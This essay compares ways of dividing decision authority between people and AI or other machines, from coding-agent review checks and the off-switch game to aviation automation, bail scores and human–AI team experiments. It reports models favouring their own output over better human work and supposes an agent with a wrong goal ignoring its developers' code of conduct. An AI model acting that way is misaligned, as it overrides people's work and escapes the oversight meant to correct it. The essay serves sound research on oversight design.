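People are poor checkers of agents. The test with planted commands supports having agents check people instead, but only for whether a command is dangerous. Judging the quality of someone's work is a different task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

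That preference matters little if the machine only advises, but if it has the final say, it can replace good work with worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the machine left 19 errors when it had the final say and accepted 90% of the person's correct objections. If a preference for its own answers lowered that share to 50%, it would leave 37. The 50% is only an illustration, because Epoch's tasks weren't yes-or-no questions. The same preference might also make the machine reject more of the person's mistaken objections, which would offset some of the added errors.

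The models may have judged badly without having a wrong goal. Either way, the result is a reason to limit what a machine checker can do. For example, it could be allowed to block a command that would delete a database, but not to replace a colleague's report with its own.

### Developers' rules on human control

Microsoft's 2026 draft code of conduct for its AI models ranks human control above finishing a task. A model that followed the code would leave a task unfinished if finishing it required overriding a limit that people had set.

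Anthropic and OpenAI have built a similar priority into the software around their coding agents. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer way and not to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. OpenAI's software stops a run after repeated rejections.

A code of conduct works only if the model follows it, and a model that learned the wrong goal in training may not. An external check can block an action even if the model ignores its instructions, but it covers only the actions that developers send to it. The two are therefore more useful together than separately.

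Both companies let users authorize some risky actions by asking for them explicitly, but Anthropic's automatic check should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do that, a user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually earn the same permissions as employees, and suggest this could happen as soon as late 2026.

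### What human authority costs

People can be too slow or too careless to use their authority well. The planted commands are strong evidence against making a person approve every action, but not against the slower kinds of control. A wrong goal affects many tasks, so correcting one output won't remove it. Developers may have to retrain the model, which Gaube and colleagues count as "systemic oversight".

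Stopping an agent can also do harm. In the off-switch game, being off is worth 0, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. If stopping were worth −10 in the example, the same as the bad outcome, deferring to a perfect human would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, no more than acting alone. Designers can reduce this harm by having the agent ask before it starts a step that it can't safely abandon.

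A more common drawback of human authority is lost work. Anthropic reports that business users of automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the people who choose it may be more productive anyway. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has a wrong goal, and human authority loses one unit of work when the goal is right. The authority is worthwhile if it prevents at least 99 units of harm when the goal is wrong. If people would catch only 13.6% of the harm, as with the planted commands, the harm at stake has to be at least about 730 units. People who disagree about human authority over agents may therefore differ on how likely a wrong goal is, how much damage it could do, or whether anyone would notice in time.

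The most serious objection to an agent that always obeys is that it will also obey someone who wants to steal from customers or spy on colleagues. The off-switch game leaves this out, because it counts only the interests of the person at the switch. An agent that refuses bad orders would help, but it would have to judge which orders are bad, and its model of what people want may be wrong.

Organizations can reduce this risk by dividing authority. The power to stop an agent is usually less dangerous than the power to direct it, so more people can safely be allowed to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent shouldn't benefit from having its output approved. Claude Code lets a company specify actions that the automated check must refuse even if an employee requests them. The agent then doesn't have to judge the employee's reasons, although someone still has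 to watch the people who write the rules.

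## When each arrangement works and when it fails

The table compares the main ways people have tried to divide authority between humans and machines. "Time" is how long the checker has to act before the decision takes effect.

| Case | First decider | Checker | Kind of check | Final authority | Time | Fallback | Main failure or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball challenges | Umpire | Cameras, if a player asks | Binding | Machine | Seconds | Umpire's call stands | Players leave most wrong calls alone |
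| Wimbledon line calls | Machine | None | None | Machine | None | Chair umpire | Silence meant both "in" and "off" |
| Airbus hard limits | Pilot | Flight computers | Binding | Machine | Under a second | Pilot without protection | False sensor readings |
| Auto GCAS | Pilot | Machine | Binding unless the pilot resists | Pilot | Seconds | Pilot alone | Unneeded pull-ups |
| Original MCAS | Pilot | Machine | Binding until the pilot cuts power | Pilot | Seconds | Manual wheel | One bad sensor, repeated activation |
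| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | Air traffic controller | Machine | Binding by rule since 2003 | Machine, with exceptions | Under a minute | Controller | Opposite orders |
| Automatic braking | Driver | Machine | Binding if the driver doesn't react | Machine | About a second | Driver alone | Misses at high speed or in the dark |
| Uber test car | Machine | Operator | Binding | Human | Seconds | None | Operator not watching |
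| Waymo | Machine | Remote staff | Advisory | Machine | Seconds to minutes | Car stops | Backlogs and wrong advice |
| AI Consult in Kenya | Clinician | AI | Advisory | Human | Minutes | Clinician alone | Ignored alerts |
| Utah renewals, phase 3 | AI | Doctor, for 5–10% of renewals | Binding, but late | Human | None | Pharmacist | Harm before review |
| Swedish mammograms (MASAI) | Radiologists | AI | Advisory | Human | Days | Two radiologists | Cancers that both miss |
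| Bail scores | Judge | Algorithm | Advisory | Human | Minutes | Judge alone | Poor overrides |
| Robodebt | Software | Recipient, then tribunal | Binding on one debt at a time | Human | Weeks | Silence counted as agreement | An unlawful rule, few appeals |
| Coding agent with prompts | User | None | None | Human | As long as needed | Agent waits | Approval by habit |
| Coding agent with automatic review | Agent | Second AI | Binding | Second AI, then user | Seconds | User approves | Overestimating what the user allowed |

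Knowing who has final authority isn't enough to predict which arrangements fail. A human had the final say in the Uber car, in Robodebt appeals and at the Kenyan clinics, but only the clinicians had worked through the case before any disagreement arose. Limiting a machine to a narrow purpose isn't enough to prevent failure, as the MCAS crashes showed.

### What experiments on human–AI teams found

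These cases differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Experiments can do better by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to people with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

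| Human–AI team compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better of the two, on tasks with fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, on tasks such as writing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

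The AI alone was right 73% of the time on two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying bird photos. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On the bird photos, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

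The person's accuracy before getting advice probably matters too. Someone who starts at 55% and accepts some good advice will usually end up between 55% and 73%, whereas for someone who starts at 81%, any net gain is enough to outperform both the person and the machine working alone. Because the human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, the meta-analysis is good evidence about humans who have the last word, but it contains very little about machines that make the final decision and take people's objections into account. An organization can also choose "the better of the two" only if it has measured both.

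The average loss may depend on the date of the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (95% range 0.18 to 0.52). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extracted numbers may be wrong.

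Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This correlation comes from experiments that also differ in other ways, but it suggests dividing the work as an alternative to having both parties judge everything. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance.

### Why an employer might choose the weaker decider

A short experiment can't show how hard people will work after months with a machine in charge. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, an employer can design an AI to choose what the employer wants. An employee has to make an effort to learn which option is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI will probably decide.

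Suppose a company has 1,000 decisions to make. Its AI can answer 800 of them and gets 90% of those right, and an employee decides the other 200. The employee is right 85% of the time after studying a case and 50% of the time otherwise. Any studying has to happen before anyone knows which cases the AI can answer. The employee values the effort of studying a case at $2 and getting to choose the outcome they favor at $5.

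Studying is worthwhile for the employee if they are in charge. But if the AI decides whenever it can, the employee's view has only a 20% chance of mattering, so studying is worth $1 on average and the employee stops studying.

| Arrangement | Does the employee study? | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the 800 cases it can answer | No | 720 + 100 = 820 |
| Employee decides everything | Yes | 850 |
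| A weaker AI decides the 500 cases it can answer | Yes | 450 + 425 = 875 |
| A stronger AI decides all 1,000 | No need | 900 |

The company does better with the employee in charge than with the first AI, even though that AI is more accurate on every case it can answer. The company does better still with an AI that fails often enough to keep the employee working. Athey told Miller (2020) that an employer might "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention".

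The model also allows for an AI designed to annoy the employee. If a biased hiring manager has the final say, an AI that recommends candidates other than the manager's favorite gives the manager a reason to read every application, even if only to argue for that favorite. The manager puts in more effort, but the hiring decisions may still be biased.

Authority motivates people only if they care about the result, which may be why Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Tennis officials showed no sign of slacking even though a machine could overrule them. An employer might therefore try other incentives before giving up a better AI. In the example, paying slightly more than $1 for each case studied would make studying worthwhile even with the first AI in charge, and the total would rise to 720 + 170 = 890. However, the employer would have difficulty checking that the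 employee really studied the case.

### Sending each case to a person or a machine

An organization can also avoid many disagreements by deciding in advance which cases go to people and which go to the machine. The abstract of a 2023 study of radiologists, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concluded that unless radiologists learned to use AI predictions better, the best design would give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to both.

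Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to draw the line. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. The AI must be *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% really are true. Anyone who simply follows it will then be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. The machine should decide when

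max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

and a person should decide otherwise. The designer doesn't need to know whether people are lazy, overconfident or distrustful, because *V*(*x*) already includes the effect on their answers.

To estimate *V*(*x*), the researchers had 1,501 US adults check 30 statements each in 2024, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done better to follow the AI. From these results, the researchers calculated that people should judge the statements the AI rated between 33% and 69%. They tested this arrangement and four others in a second experiment. The figure for the AI alone was calculated.

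| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person decides without the AI | 68.9% |
| Person decides after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Person decides after seeing one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, person sees its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

Sorting the cases produced almost all of the benefit. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Sorting also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

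People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. This drop in effort did only modest damage, and overconfidence mattered more. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The AI alone would score 86.4%, and people deciding with its help would score 83.0%. The best sorting rule would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would beat the AI alone by only about 0.4 points. These estimates assume people would respond to the new AI's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test's answer key. The best rule might send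 professional fact-checkers a larger share of the statements than it sends these volunteers.

Many AI systems don't give calibrated probabilities. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a common setup in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it. Experts grade a sample of the answers, and a statistical test then sets a cutoff score and a maximum number of attempts that keep the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. If a company tested only one cutoff, 59 correct answers in a row would give it 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5%. Testing several cutoffs takes more grading, because there are more chances for a bad one to pass by luck.

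On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts graded more of them, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Even with the better method, experts had to handle three-quarters of the questions.

A person can also judge just part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scored all ten, and adding human judgments on the three most useful aspects predicted the reviewers' overall score almost as well as adding all ten. A person should judge an aspect if human opinions on it vary in ways the AI's scores don't track, and if that variation affects the overall score. If the AI's scores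 are always too high but rank papers as people do, human judgment adds little, because subtracting a constant corrects the scores. The result may be optimistic, since another AI extracted the human judgments from existing reviews. The researchers would leave the final decision with a person.

The main weakness of sorting is that no person reviews the cases where the machine is confident but wrong. Whoever sets the cutoff also gains influence over the decisions, as Kentucky's legislature did over bail.

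### Accuracy, shared errors and private information

Sorting works well when each party is better at a different, recognizable group of cases. A person who makes more errors overall can still improve the result if they know something the machine doesn't and can tell when it matters. The best bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study seemed to do this, but most of their colleagues didn't.

When a human and a machine rely on the same evidence, their agreement can mislead. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a test result multiplies the odds by four, raising the chance to about 31%. If an AI reads the same result and reports the same fourfold increase, the doctor has learned nothing new. But a doctor who treats the AI as a separate source will multiply the odds by four again and put the chance at 64%.

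Amin, Bennouna and colleagues modeled this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). If the person and the AI have mostly different information, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With heavy overlap, the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone, and they should never decide together. In every version, letting the AI decide alone eventually works best if the AI keeps improving. This assumes that people don't get better at using it, which training or better software could change.

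The cases support the view that separate evidence is important. Collision-avoidance units have information that air traffic controllers lack, while the AI in Kano had only the health worker's notes and didn't help with diagnosis. Multiple machines can also make the same error, as the frozen sensors did off Perpignan.

### Time, reversibility and unequal costs

A right to override a decision is useful only if people have time to react before it takes effect and can tell what to object to. People who received Robodebt notices had plenty of time, but they couldn't tell what to dispute.

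If a mistake is easy to undo, the check can come afterward, as in baseball. If a mistake is permanent and waiting is safe, a person should approve the decision first, as with launching a missile or deleting a database. If a mistake is permanent and waiting is also dangerous, the most useful human decisions come earlier, when engineers and regulators set limits on what the machine may do. Automatic braking is an example, though Uber set those limits badly.

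One of the two possible mistakes is usually more harmful than the other, so it may be worth having a person check only one of the machine's two possible answers. In insurance that is usually the denial, but in cancer screening it may be the all-clear.

### Does supervision get worse as machines improve?

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argue that people become worse supervisors as a machine becomes more reliable, which they call the control problem. Supervisors may be unable to follow what a fast machine is doing. They also can't stay alert for long when nothing happens, come to trust the machine too much, and lose the skill to take over. Their argument focuses on excessive trust, which seems to affect experts as much as novices and to persist despite training.

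According to this argument, a clearly flawed machine keeps its supervisor alert and a nearly perfect one makes few errors to catch, so the dangerous machine is the one in between, which works almost all the time. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and co-authors would therefore generally avoid having a person only watch such a machine. They prefer to split the decision, automating only the parts that a machine does better than people and leaving the person with absorbing work. One of their examples is a system that New Zealand's accident insurer planned in 2018, in which software would approve simple claims and pass the rest to staff, but could not decline any.

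Uber's operator and the coding agents' users fit this account well. But when people work out their own answer, they often trust the machine too little, as many of the bail judges, Kenyan clinicians and fact-checkers did. The control problem seems to arise mainly when a person's job is to watch or approve, so it is a weaker objection to human authority in general.

A human and a machine together can become safer even when the human's supervision gets worse, if the machine improves enough. Suppose the machine's errors fall by half. If the supervisor's catch rate drops from 90% to 85%, uncaught errors still fall, from 10% of the original number of errors to 7.5%. If the catch rate drops to 70%, uncaught errors rise to 15%. An organization therefore needs to measure the catch rate again after each upgrade.

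Zerilli and co-authors also treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as almost the same standard, but a machine can be better than a human and still far from perfect. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the machine made half as many errors as the person, yet a good checker cut the errors from 50 to 19. A complacent checker would give up that improvement.

Supervisors may not realize that they have stopped being effective, so their confidence is poor evidence that their review works. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, visibly failed, or had a defect that passed the available tests. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

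Too much work can have the same effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents produce more than people can review, human checking may fail long before any visible accident. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that there will be too much AI output to review well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and calls approval without comprehension meaningless. That goes slightly too far, since someone who can't follow a program may still know that it shouldn't access the payroll.

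A check is more useful if people can easily tell when it has stopped working. At Wimbledon, a regular signal that the system was running would have exposed the failure. Planted errors can similarly show when human checkers are missing mistakes, and they give people who rarely see a real error something to catch.

### Can each party check the other?

People and machines both make mistakes, so an organization might have each check the other. But it still needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a person and a machine both review an AI agent's proposed actions, and their errors are independent.

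| Who can stop an action | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 5% |
| Machine alone | 10% | 4% |
| Either one | 2% | 8.8% |
| Only both together | 28% | 0.2% |

Letting either the person or the machine stop an action prevents nearly all dangerous actions but also stops more safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, adding the person's veto to the machine's prevents 0.8 more dangerous actions on average and stops about 48 more safe ones. The added veto is worthwhile if a dangerous action does at least 59 times as much harm as a needless stop.

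Some rules favor an outcome, so neither party needs to be in charge. Requiring both a machine's warning and a person's consent for a nuclear launch favors not launching. In standard Swedish breast screening, either radiologist can send a case to discussion, which favors a second look.

The arrangement depends on the person and the machine making errors independently. If the person missed every danger that the machine missed, 10% of dangerous actions would go ahead instead of 2%. People may also work less hard when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

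Mutual checking also needs an outcome that is safe when the human and the machine disagree. When two aircraft are on a collision course, there is no time to reach agreement, so regulators had to give one instruction priority. An AI agent can't always stop safely during a disagreement either.

A third party can break the tie, but it then has the final say, and the limits on its power matter as much as its accuracy. Robodebt's tribunal corrected individual debts while the department kept the rule that produced them. Someone also has to decide which outcome a tie should favor. That choice depends on how much harm people will accept from each kind of mistake, so a better record of spotting errors doesn't qualify either checker to make it.
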